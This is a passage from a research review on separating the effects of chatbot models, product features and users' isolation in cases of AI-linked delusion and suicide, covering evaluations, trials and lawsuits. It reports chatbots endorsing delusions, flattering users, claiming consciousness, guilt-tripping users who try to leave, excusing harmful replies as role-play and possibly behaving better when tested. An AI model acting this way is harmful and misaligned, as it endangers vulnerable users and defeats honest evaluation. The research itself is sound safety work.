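4. Another model, GPT-5.1, read each reply with the messages before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well it matched the behaviour in question. A reply above a set cut-off counted as showing that behaviour.
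5. Human raters had already labelled a sample of messages, which allowed a check on this way of grading. The grader matched the majority of them 77.9% of the time. Its kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.57.

The table gives the share of replies that fell into the delusional category, which covers endorsing a delusion and three related behaviours.

| Source of the replies | Delusional replies |
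|---|---|
| Original chatbots, from the logs | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

The top row is a poor baseline. About 64% of the original replies came from GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o did much better when Moore and colleagues reran it on the same logs. They had chosen stretches because the chatbot behaved badly in them, so new replies from the same model were likely to look better. The original conversations may also have involved a system prompt, memory or a different version of GPT-4o.

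GPT-5.4's score is 71 points below that of the original replies but only 35 points below that of the GPT-4o rerun, and the smaller gap is the fairer measure of the effect of changing the model. Even the smaller gap may slightly overstate that effect, because GPT-4o wrote most of the earlier chatbot messages in each stretch, so only GPT-4o was continuing in its own style.

A model that rarely endorses delusions does not necessarily protect users from other harms. Qwen3.5-9B was among the best on delusions, but it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. Newer and larger models were not reliably better. Claude Haiku 4.5 deepened the relationship with the user, for example by declaring affection, in 13.6% of replies, compared with 27.0% for the larger and newer Claude Opus 4.7.

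The newest models tested in *DelusionEval* were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. By December 2026 the same companies were offering GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, and the older models' scores may not apply to them. A model's age or size is not a reliable guide to its score either, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than a smaller model in the same family and GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

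### What a long history does to the replies

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's replies depend on the earlier conversation. One researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a conversation with an early version of GPT-5. Over 116 turns, Lee came to believe that reality was a computer simulation and that he could edit it. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and was claiming to be conscious.

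The researchers then tested five models with none of this history, its first 50 turns or all 116, presenting the chatbot's replies as the model's own. They followed this with one of 16 test messages, such as a plan to stop psychiatric medication or to cut off family. Four of the messages made sense only after the full history. Human coders who did not know which model had replied rated risky and protective behaviour from 0 to 3.

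| Model | Risk | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The top three models did not differ significantly from one another, nor did the bottom two, but each of the top three differed significantly from each of the bottom two. With no history, Grok told a user who wanted to drop his family for "the mission" how to block texts and change phone numbers.

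The history affected GPT-4o much more. Its risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half of it and 2.12 with all of it. When asked about its consciousness, it first denied being conscious and attributed its apparent adaptation to algorithms. After the full history, it answered as Anima: "I am becoming…" The model tested was the original May 2024 release, so the sycophantic update of April 2025 does not explain the result.

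The same history had the opposite effect on the two safer models, which intervened more as it grew longer. They often used their relationship with Lee to intervene, taking responsibility for earlier mistakes so that Lee would not feel betrayed. Nicholls and colleagues conclude that a model can either adopt the worldview in earlier dialogue or evaluate that dialogue as evidence.

*DelusionEval* reports less encouraging results for recent models. GPT-5.4 gave more delusional replies when Moore and colleagues added earlier messages from the same log. They also report that failures to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages. The two studies used different models, histories and scores, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. The results may differ because Lee's history is obviously alarming, and a cautious model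 can treat it as a list of symptoms. Hundreds of messages from a real log may contain far fewer obvious warning signs.

Most of the results from Nicholls and colleagues rest on one reply per model for each message and length of history. They checked two combinations by generating five more replies for each. Claude's stance was identical every time. Grok affirmed a veiled suicidal statement in four of its five replies and hedged in the other. Its tendency was therefore fairly stable, but the reply a particular user got would have depended partly on chance.

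### Simulated users who answer back

In a replayed conversation, the user never reacts to the model under test. A second model can play the user instead, as in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that *Nature Medicine* published in revised form in August. The study created 30 characters by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as seeking agreement or permission for something risky. Each character talked to each of nine models three times, for up to ten turns, and another model graded the 810 conversations on 13 kinds of risk.

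In the preprint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the most. Newer models were safer than older ones except in the Grok family. Risk usually built up over several turns and rose fastest with characters who had mania or psychosis.

The differences between models also depended on the user. GPT-4o was riskier for users with psychosis or mania than for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was protective for nearly everyone. A model that does well with most people can therefore have a good average score even if it does badly with people in a manic episode.

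The drawback of this realism is that only the character stays fixed. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tested a chatbot with and without an added step for recognising delusions, using the same character each time, a former teacher with messianic beliefs. By turn 13 the two conversations had diverged, although in both she was planning to take her mother out of a medical facility against advice. Late replies in the two conversations therefore answered different messages. The whole conversations can still be compared, because the chatbot's own earlier replies helped cause the divergence.

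The published version of Weilnhammer and colleagues' study adds a counterfactual experiment that nobody could run on a real person. Replacing a single concerning reply early in a conversation made the later exchanges safer, according to the University of Oxford.

### Objections to the tests

Simulated users may not behave like patients. *Nature Medicine*'s editors raised this concern, and in response Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate samples of the conversations. The *Peer Review File* (2026) reports that the simulated messages averaged 4.14 out of 5 for realism and that 80% of ratings were 4 or 5. However, realistic messages are easier to produce than a realistic month of use, and one reviewer pointed out that people in recent tragedies had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, not ten. *DelusionEval* avoids the problem by using real users, but only 18, all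 of whom had reported harm.

Graders make mistakes too. In the same check, the automatic grader's scores correlated with clinicians' scores at 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between pairs of clinicians who rated the same reply. Random errors of this kind make differences between models harder to detect but do not create them.

Differences between models' scores could come from AI graders favouring their own company's models. In one study, where a Claude model came out safest, a reviewer noticed that Claude seemed to rate its own replies as less concerning than GPT-5.2 rated them. In *DelusionEval*, an OpenAI model did the grading and OpenAI's newest models did well. The best evidence against this explanation is the study by Nicholls and colleagues, in which blinded human coders placed one Claude model and one OpenAI model in the safer group, so favouritism cannot explain the large gap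 between the groups.

Some grading is weaker than this. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, built 2,160 scenarios from 18 reported cases and ran them on four models. Their grader rated 37% of the replies as ones that would make things worse, but it was not given the earlier conversation. That context matters because "You should trust your instincts" is good advice for someone choosing a career but dangerous for someone who believes that his neighbours are poisoning him.

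A third worry is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their data might reveal the test, because the software that removed names sometimes inserted fictional full names with professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat. If models do behave better under test, that casts doubt on their good scores but not their bad ones, since they behaved badly even while being tested.

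The error can also go in the opposite direction if a model mistakes a test for a story. Grok seemed to respond to the genre of a message, answering supernatural claims with rituals and science fiction with more science fiction. In *DelusionEval*, a large Qwen model's written reasoning often justified harmful replies as creative writing or role-play. But a sincere delusion can read like fiction, so a model that makes this mistake in a test may well make it with a patient.

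Most of these studies also accessed the models through an API, without the memory and instructions that a consumer app adds. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) is an exception that directly compares API and app access. Whether a model behaves the same way in its app is a question about deployment design.

### Which side drives the conversation

A test with a fixed user measures how the model responds to a person, but in real conversations the person also responds to the model. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two influences in 390,447 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots. They found the participants through the Human Line Project and media contacts. Software marked 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

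The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message gives a push to the messages that follow. The push fades at a steady rate:

push left after *t* turns = initial push × ½^(*t* / half-life)

Pushes from several messages add up, so delusional messages close together have a stronger combined effect. Each party can influence the other and its own later messages, which makes four pathways. The pushes are in log-odds, a scale on which adding 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

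| Pathway | Initial push | Half-life in turns | Average push over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message very strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect almost vanished within a few turns. The chatbot's influence on the user started weaker but lasted longer. It averaged 0.38, which multiplies the odds of a delusional message from the user by about 1.5. The chatbot's influence on itself had the largest average, roughly tripling the odds of a delusional message from the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user starts it.

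To test whether the chatbot affected the user, the researchers removed the pathway from chatbot to user and fitted the model again. It fit the logs much worse, by far more than chance would explain. This counts against the simplest version of a possibility Pierre and colleagues had raised, that a chatbot merely accompanies a delusion that would have developed anyway.

The method shows that the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's later ones, but Mehta and colleagues note that prediction over time is necessary for causation, not sufficient. A hidden factor, such as a week without sleep, could drive both sets of messages. The chatbot's apparent influence on itself has a plausible mechanism, because the software feeds its earlier replies back to it. But part of that pattern could also arise because both parties stayed on the same subject for fifty messages.

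If the feedback is real, knowing who mentioned the delusion first is not enough to attribute the harm. A user can introduce a belief that would have faded in a day, and the chatbot can then keep it alive for a month. Removing either the user's first message or the chatbot's persistence might prevent the outcome, so the shares of the two sides overlap, as those of isolation and the sycophantic model did in the invented table.

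The finding also complicates the focus on flattery, because in these logs a model's consistency with what it had said earlier did more to sustain delusions than its agreement with the user did. Developers generally want that consistency. Mehta and colleagues therefore want tests of whether a model can recover after a bad reply. The replayed histories come close to such a test, and the apologies Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 gave Lee suggest that a model can recover.

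### From a worse reply to a worse outcome

These studies leave little doubt that models respond differently to the same messages from the same user. One model helps to plan a break with the family, while another suggests talking to someone. A company therefore cannot argue that a user's state of mind determined what its chatbot wrote.

A simulated user can't be harmed, so testing with one doesn't show how a worse reply affects a real person. Randomised experiments on people partly answer that question. Researchers randomly assign some people to a flattering chatbot and others to a more neutral one. This makes the groups alike on average, so a difference afterwards can be attributed to the replies. Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues published work on this in *Science* in March 2026, titled *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

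*Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* describes the same pattern. Flattering replies made people more confident in their beliefs and less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict with someone else. People also preferred and trusted these replies, which makes the effect hard for users to guard against.

Becoming more confident in one's beliefs is at least a step toward delusion, and a person who stops repairing quarrels may become more isolated. But being surer that a flatmate was in the wrong is much less serious than psychosis, and these findings don't measure illness or death. An experiment that did would have to expose people for weeks to a chatbot that encouraged their delusions, which Mehta and colleagues rule out as unethical.

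The replies with the best scores may also not be the ones that help most. Mehta and colleagues cite clinical work suggesting that contradicting a delusion often fails. One of the *Nature Medicine* reviewers pointed out that good therapy for psychosis relies on validating a patient's feelings and making unusual experiences seem less frightening, rather than on challenging beliefs as such. A grader that rewards challenges and referrals might give a higher score to a chatbot that a frightened person stops using after two messages.

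Researchers can use the tests to find out which real models belong in the "cautious" column of the invented table of four risks and which belong in the "sycophantic" column. They need data from people to fill in the number of episodes in each column.

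## Testing the product built around the model

To test deployment design, researchers keep the model the same and change one feature of the product. In the invented case, the man who suspects his employer would talk to the same model in two versions of an app, only one of which remembers last night's conversation. In practice, researchers randomly assign many people to each version and compare the groups.

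Companies routinely run experiments like this. In an A/B test, a company gives groups of users different versions of a product and compares their reactions. But it may measure whether people like a version or keep using it, which is weak evidence of whether they are sleeping or still seeing their friends.

The features below are the most likely to matter for suicide and delusions. The paths from feature to harm are hypotheses, and every feature could plausibly increase or reduce the risk.

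| Feature | How it could harm | How it could protect |
|---|---|---|
| Memory across chats | Carries a delusion into the next conversation | Gives the model signs that a user is getting worse |
| Very long sessions | Cut into sleep and fill the model's input with its own earlier replies | Keep a desperate person talking until help arrives |
| Romantic personas | Compete with human relationships | Give a lonely person some company |
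| Messages that discourage leaving | Prolong use after the user wanted to stop | Delay someone who is about to act on a suicidal thought |
| Age checks | Remove safeguards from a child whom they misjudge as an adult | Keep children away from adult features |
| Crisis referral | Feels like a brush-off when it repeats | Connects the user with a trained person |
| Alerts to parents | Discourage a teenager from confiding in anyone | Bring in someone who can act that evening |
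| Human review | Exposes private messages to strangers | Catches gradual changes that filters miss |

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI tested some product features on people. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of three forms of the chatbot: text, a neutral, professional voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. They also randomly assigned the kind of conversation. Some people could talk about anything, some got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

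The researchers then predicted each person's score in the fourth week from their starting score, assigned groups, age, gender and daily time with the chatbot. People who used either voice scored slightly lower on loneliness and emotional dependence on the chatbot than people who used text. For loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, the coefficients were −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one. For emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, they were −0.07 and −0.11. Personal conversations left people a little lonelier than open-ended ones (0.03) but less dependent (−0.06).

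These comparisons hold daily time constant, but the voices also changed how long people talked. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day and the engaging-voice group 6.16. If a voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer makes them more dependent, then holding time constant leaves out that part of the harm. A company deciding whether to launch a voice needs to know its total effect, including the effect of the extra minutes.

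The results on heavy use are only correlational, because Fang and colleagues did not assign how much time each person spent with the chatbot. People who spent more time with it ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, with more signs of compulsive use. But someone who had a miserable third week may have talked to the chatbot more because of it, and adjusting for loneliness at the start of the month does not account for that. A proper test would randomly assign some people to five minutes a day and others to an hour.

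On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and saw less of other people. Since everyone used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial also provides little evidence about extreme use, because even its heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day.

### Memory and warmth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a later British trial, tested memory directly. The researchers worked mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. They had 2,028 British adults talk to an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In half of the randomly assigned conditions, the model could draw on the user's earlier chats.

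People noticed the memory, rating how much the chatbot seemed to remember at 83.6 out of 100 with it and 33.0 without it. Memory did not change how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot, and it had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. But it shifted their view of the chatbot about 3 points from tool towards friend, and it raised their impression that AI is conscious by 4.5 points.

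This is evidence against a large effect of memory on ordinary users who chat for ten minutes a day. It is much weaker evidence about people with a growing delusion, because a sample of the general population contains few of them. Trials of this size cannot measure severe harm. At the highest of the four invented risks in the table, 20 episodes a year per 100,000 users, we would expect 0.03 episodes in a four-week trial with 2,028 people. Researchers therefore have to measure milder outcomes, such as attachment, and argue separately that these lead to severe harm.

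Kirk and colleagues also varied how relationship-seeking the model's replies were, using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it wrote. Steering in one direction produced more humour, professed feelings and interest in the user, and steering in the opposite direction produced a colder, more formal manner. Because steering acts inside the model, this part of the trial tests model behaviour, though a company might get similar warmth by writing a persona into the system prompt.

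The warmer models increased users' sadness at the end of conversations by 6.0 points out of 100 compared with the colder ones, and their intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8. They did not improve emotional or social health. About one extra person in every 23 given a warm model rather than a cold one came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest model put some people off.

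These results seem to conflict with the MIT and OpenAI trial, in which the engaging voice was associated with less dependence than text. But the engaging voice's replies were no warmer in content than the text replies. By an automated count, 47% of ChatGPT's text replies were empathetic, compared with 43% in the engaging voice and 29% in the neutral voice. The text and voice conditions also differed in both medium and instructions, so comparing them can't show which mattered.

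In the British trial, people who discussed emotional matters with the chatbot ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. But they did no worse than people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations took up time people could have spent better, rather than harming them directly. They did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so the comparison with the single-chat group is less secure.

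### When the user says goodbye

The cleanest test of a single feature concerns how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times for each app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making the user feel guilty or by ignoring the goodbye.

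| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app does not have to behave this way. But the audit cannot show where the behaviour comes from, because the apps may differ in their models as well as their instructions. Users also created some of the characters on Character.AI, and may have written the clinginess themselves.

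The researchers removed that uncertainty in an experiment with 1,161 Americans. Everyone talked for 15 minutes to the same chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, and then sent a goodbye. Only the reply to the goodbye differed. After a polite farewell, people stayed 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. After the reply "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite one. Since everyone used the same model, the scripted reply caused the difference.

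Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" line, and anger led people to write more in reply to the pushier lines. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave.

The outcome is still only a minute or so of extra chat among paid volunteers whom the researchers had told to say goodbye. The same trick could do real damage if it worked every night on someone who was already sleeping badly, but the experiment included nobody in that position. Many people also leave without saying goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues examined three sets of real chatbot conversations and found goodbyes in only 11.5% to 23.2% of them, though they were more common in longer conversations.

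### The GPT-4o update as a release decision

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 shows how a company can test a product and still miss the harm. The update's scores and a small A/B test looked good. Some expert testers had doubts, but OpenAI later said that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in their work because some of them were more worried about the model's tone and style.

An A/B test was a poor way to catch this fault because people tend to like flattery. Kirk and colleagues found a similar problem with warmth. People rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but just 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A company that compares versions after a few chats will therefore overestimate how much people will like the warmer one a month later, and it will learn nothing about users' health.

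The people at OpenAI who approved the launch could have stopped it. The testers could raise doubts but not block the release, and users outside the A/B test could object only after the update went live. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers' impressions. He also suspected that ChatGPT's new memory had played a part.

People can describe the same event as a model fault or a deployment fault because they have different alternatives in mind. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* attributes the sycophancy to the update itself. This makes it a model fault, since restoring the previous weights removed the update's behaviour from the same app. Willison criticises the decision to release the update. This makes it a deployment fault, since the sycophancy would have reached far fewer people if OpenAI had kept the same weights in the laboratory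 for another month and tested them for it. Either change would have prevented the same harm, so it makes no sense to ask which was the real fault.

Besides changing its training and system prompts, OpenAI promised to widen its evaluations and let more users try a model before its release. Giving every user the same personality was also a product decision, and OpenAI conceded that, with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference".

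### Features that changed after deaths

Companies have altered their products after families sued over deaths. The first suit against Character.AI and Google concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had sexualised conversations with a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character before he died by suicide. In October 2025, Character.AI announced it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters, and introduced a new age-checking system. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that the two companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several such cases. The filings contained no admission of liability.

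OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, soon after the Raines sued. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off its memory, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of self-harm. The software that predicts which users are under 18 matters because many teenagers will never link their account to a parent's.

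Nolan reports no measured effect of Character.AI's ban, and three months would have been too short to detect an effect on deaths. None of the trials by Fang, Kirk or De Freitas and their colleagues tested age checks, crisis referral, alerts to parents or human review, so they cannot show whether OpenAI's new controls work. The safeguards a company adds after a death show what it was willing to change, which may not be what caused the death.

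The ban's effects would be hard to interpret even with good data. It removed the model, the characters and the long sessions at once, so a fall in harm would show that the product as a whole had mattered, but not which part. The families' lawyers also worried about cutting off dependent users suddenly, and any harm from that could hide a benefit in the first few weeks.

The age limit offers a way to measure the effect. Users a few months under 18 are much like users a few months over 18, but only the younger group lost open-ended chat. If hospital visits for self-harm fell only in the younger group, the ban would be the likely reason. Researchers would need the company's records of who used the app before the ban, and would need to account for teenagers who lied about their age or moved to another app. OpenAI could make a similar comparison between countries, since it did not introduce age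 prediction everywhere at once.

### A school between the company and the child

Other organisations sometimes make decisions about a model after the company that trained it. In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old in North Carolina sued Google over Gemini, its family of AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) summarises the complaint. The girl, whom it calls Emma, allegedly had no history of mental illness when she began using Gemini heavily in December 2025, on a laptop her school required her to use. The complaint alleges that Gemini convinced her she had major psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress. She survived. Google told AFP that it was reviewing the claims and took them very seriously. It argues that Gemini has safeguards against self-harm.

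The school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT, according to The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026). Emma reached Gemini through Google's search engine instead. PBS explains that an AI summary appears automatically above ordinary search results, and that asking a follow-up question takes the user into AI Mode, which keeps track of the conversation as a chatbot does. School administrators have complained that they could not turn off these features, according to a *New York Times* report in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026).

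Emma's school had blocked two other chatbots, so it would very likely have blocked Gemini if it had been given an off switch. If the complaint is right that the laptop was her only access to Gemini, that would probably have prevented the conversations. This is a strong argument that the product's design mattered, whatever Gemini wrote. In the week of the suit, Google announced that it would disable AI tools by default for schools, but an executive told the *Times* that schools still could not have search without any AI. A separate class action, filed on 1 December, seeks a court order requiring Google to disable the AI features in its education products, according to Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026).

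The school's decisions also affected what happened. Its monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral" in March 2026 and sent a crisis alert, which led Emma's parents to step in while she was writing a suicide note. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the family's lawyers, says that someone had set up the software wrongly, so the alert went to a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier. The alert seems to have protected Emma, but only because this former employee acted on it. According to the complaint, Google's products sent no alert.

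The suit also blames the model, Gemini 3 Flash, which came out in the month when Emma's heavy use began. The complaint cites tests by KORA, a research group, in which the model handled teenagers' mental health problems appropriately only 7% of the time and scored 33% lower on safety than its predecessor. Researchers could check this by sending the same messages from a simulated 13-year-old to Gemini 3 Flash and its predecessor within AI Mode. They could then compare Gemini 3 Flash in AI Mode with the same model in the Gemini app for schools.

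The schools' app might not have been much safer. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, rated it a high risk, partly because of unsafe replies about mental health and partly because it treats an 11-year-old much like a school leaver. Neither comparison would measure the effect of an off switch, which determines whether a child can talk to the model at all.

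### Telling the product from the model

The best way to distinguish a product's effect from a model's is to vary both in the same experiment. Suppose researchers could test two models, one of them sycophantic, each with memory on and off. The company sells the sycophantic model with memory on. The invented figures below show three possible results, in severe episodes per 100,000 users a year.

| What the results point to | Cautious model, no memory | Cautious model, memory | Sycophantic model, no memory | Sycophantic model, memory |
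|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product | 4 | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| The model | 4 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| The combination | 4 | 5 | 5 | 13 |

The product on sale causes the same 13 episodes in every row, so its safety record alone cannot tell the three possibilities apart.

The results point to the product if switching off a feature removes most of the excess harm with either model, while swapping the model makes little difference. In the top row, switching off memory prevents 8 of the 13 episodes and swapping the model prevents 1. The reverse pattern would point to the model. Before concluding that a feature is harmful in general, researchers should repeat the test with more than two models and measure outcomes in people as well as comparing replies.

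In the bottom row, either change prevents 8 episodes, and 7 of the 13 happen only when the sycophantic model and memory are both present, so those 7 are attributable to the combination. Tests of replies have already shown something similar. When Nicholls and colleagues gave several models the same long, delusional history, GPT-4o became more dangerous while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became more protective. The effect of long sessions therefore depends on the model, and researchers can't assign a single effect to the product.

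Sometimes the effects of the model and the product cannot be separated because nobody can change one without the other. One example is a persona that a company has trained into the weights for one app. A company may also change the model and a feature for everyone at nearly the same time, as OpenAI did for paying users in April 2025. If OpenAI has kept the old weights, it could replay conversations from that month through both versions of GPT-4o, with memory on and off. That would show how much each change affected the replies, but not what would have happened to users if they had received different ones.

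## Measuring the part played by isolation and other conditions

Researchers can swap one model for another or switch off a memory feature, but they cannot deprive someone of friends for a year. Most evidence on surrounding conditions therefore comes from observing people whose lives already differ. Much of it concerns isolation, which can mean having few contacts or feeling cut off from other people. Most questionnaires measure the feeling, loneliness, which people can have even when they live with many others.

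### Four places for isolation

Isolation can stand in four different places in the history of a harm:

- *Confounder*: isolation leads to heavy chatbot use, and isolation also leads to illness. Heavy users then fall ill more often even if chatbots do nothing to them.
- *Mediator*: heavy chatbot use leads to isolation, and the isolation leads to illness.
- *Interaction*: bad replies and isolation together lead to more illness than the sum of their separate effects, as in the four-risk example.
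- *Outcome*: heavy chatbot use leads to isolation, which is itself the harm, whether or not the person ever falls ill.

A statistician who sees more illness among heavy users will usually want to adjust for isolation by comparing them with light users who are equally isolated. Whether that helps depends on which came first, the isolation or the heavy use. The figures below are invented and cover one year.

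| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 18 episodes among 60,000 people | 6 episodes among 20,000 people |
| Not isolated | 4 episodes among 40,000 people | 8 episodes among 80,000 people |
| Everyone | 22 episodes among 100,000 people | 14 episodes among 100,000 people |

Heavy users have 8 more episodes per 100,000 people than light users. But the risk is 30 in 100,000 for isolated people and 10 in 100,000 for everyone else, however much they use a chatbot. After adjusting for isolation, the difference between heavy and light users is zero.

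Suppose that all these people became isolated before they had heard of chatbots, and that isolated people used chatbots more. Then the right answer is zero, and the unadjusted comparison would lead us to wrongly attribute 8 episodes to chatbots.

Suppose instead that the two groups started out alike, with 20% isolated in each, and that heavy use raised the share to 60% by taking up evenings people used to spend with friends. Heavy use then caused all 8 extra episodes, more than a third of the heavy users' total, and the adjustment hides them. The table is identical in both cases, so no calculation from it can show which is true.

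The remedy is to measure isolation before heavy use begins and adjust only for that measurement. This is difficult because isolation may come both before heavy use and after it. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that socially anxious people may prefer chatbots because there is no risk of rejection, and may then lose chances to check their beliefs against other people's.

*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a case that involved both kinds of isolation. A 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history felt lonely in her marriage and began to confide in a chatbot. Over the following year, her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night. She spoke less to her husband and withdrew from other people. The chatbot's replies came to resemble what she wished her husband would say, and she became convinced that he was secretly writing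 them. She was lonely before she started using the chatbot, but some of her isolation developed afterwards, so an investigator who treated all of it as a background condition would understate the part the chatbot may have played.

### Following the same people over time

Repeated surveys of the same people can show which change tends to come first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Of the 2,149 people who answered at least one survey, between 26% and 30% at any given time had recently used chatbots socially, such as for company or advice about their lives (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

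People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots four months later. People whose use had risen also tended to feel more isolated in the next survey. Major life events such as moving house or breaking up with a partner did not predict more chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the pattern.

This is consistent with isolation being both a cause and a result of chatbot use. But the evidence that use leads to isolation rests on one question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more, but their use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says that the broader measure captures a stable self-image, which she would not expect chatbots to change. That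 may be right, but a sceptic could equally argue that the effect disappeared because the broader measure is better. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory, and fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, tested isolation as a mediator. They surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 of a standard deviation less time with other people in person. Each standard deviation of in-person time went with about 0.14 more well-being. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

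0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 of a standard deviation less well-being

By Zhang and colleagues' figures, lower human contact accounts for only about a quarter of the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. The rest of the link was 0.06, three times the indirect effect through contact. They conclude that lower contact mainly explained the link because the rest was not statistically significant, but a lack of significance does not mean the rest was zero.

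The order of events is also uncertain, since use, in-person time and well-being in this calculation all come from the second survey. Someone who became depressed during the year might have stopped seeing friends and then turned to the app. How intensely people used the app at the first survey predicted their later well-being only indirectly, through continued use, and by just 0.03 of a standard deviation. Heavier users and happier people were less likely to return for the second survey. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they had measured but could not correct for others.

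Other repeated surveys give weaker grounds for blaming chatbots. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. At a single point in time, people who used ChatGPT to ask questions or seek advice were lonelier and had lower well-being. The analysis of change over six months found no such link. The researchers suggest that the effect may be brief, but lonely people may also ask for more advice.

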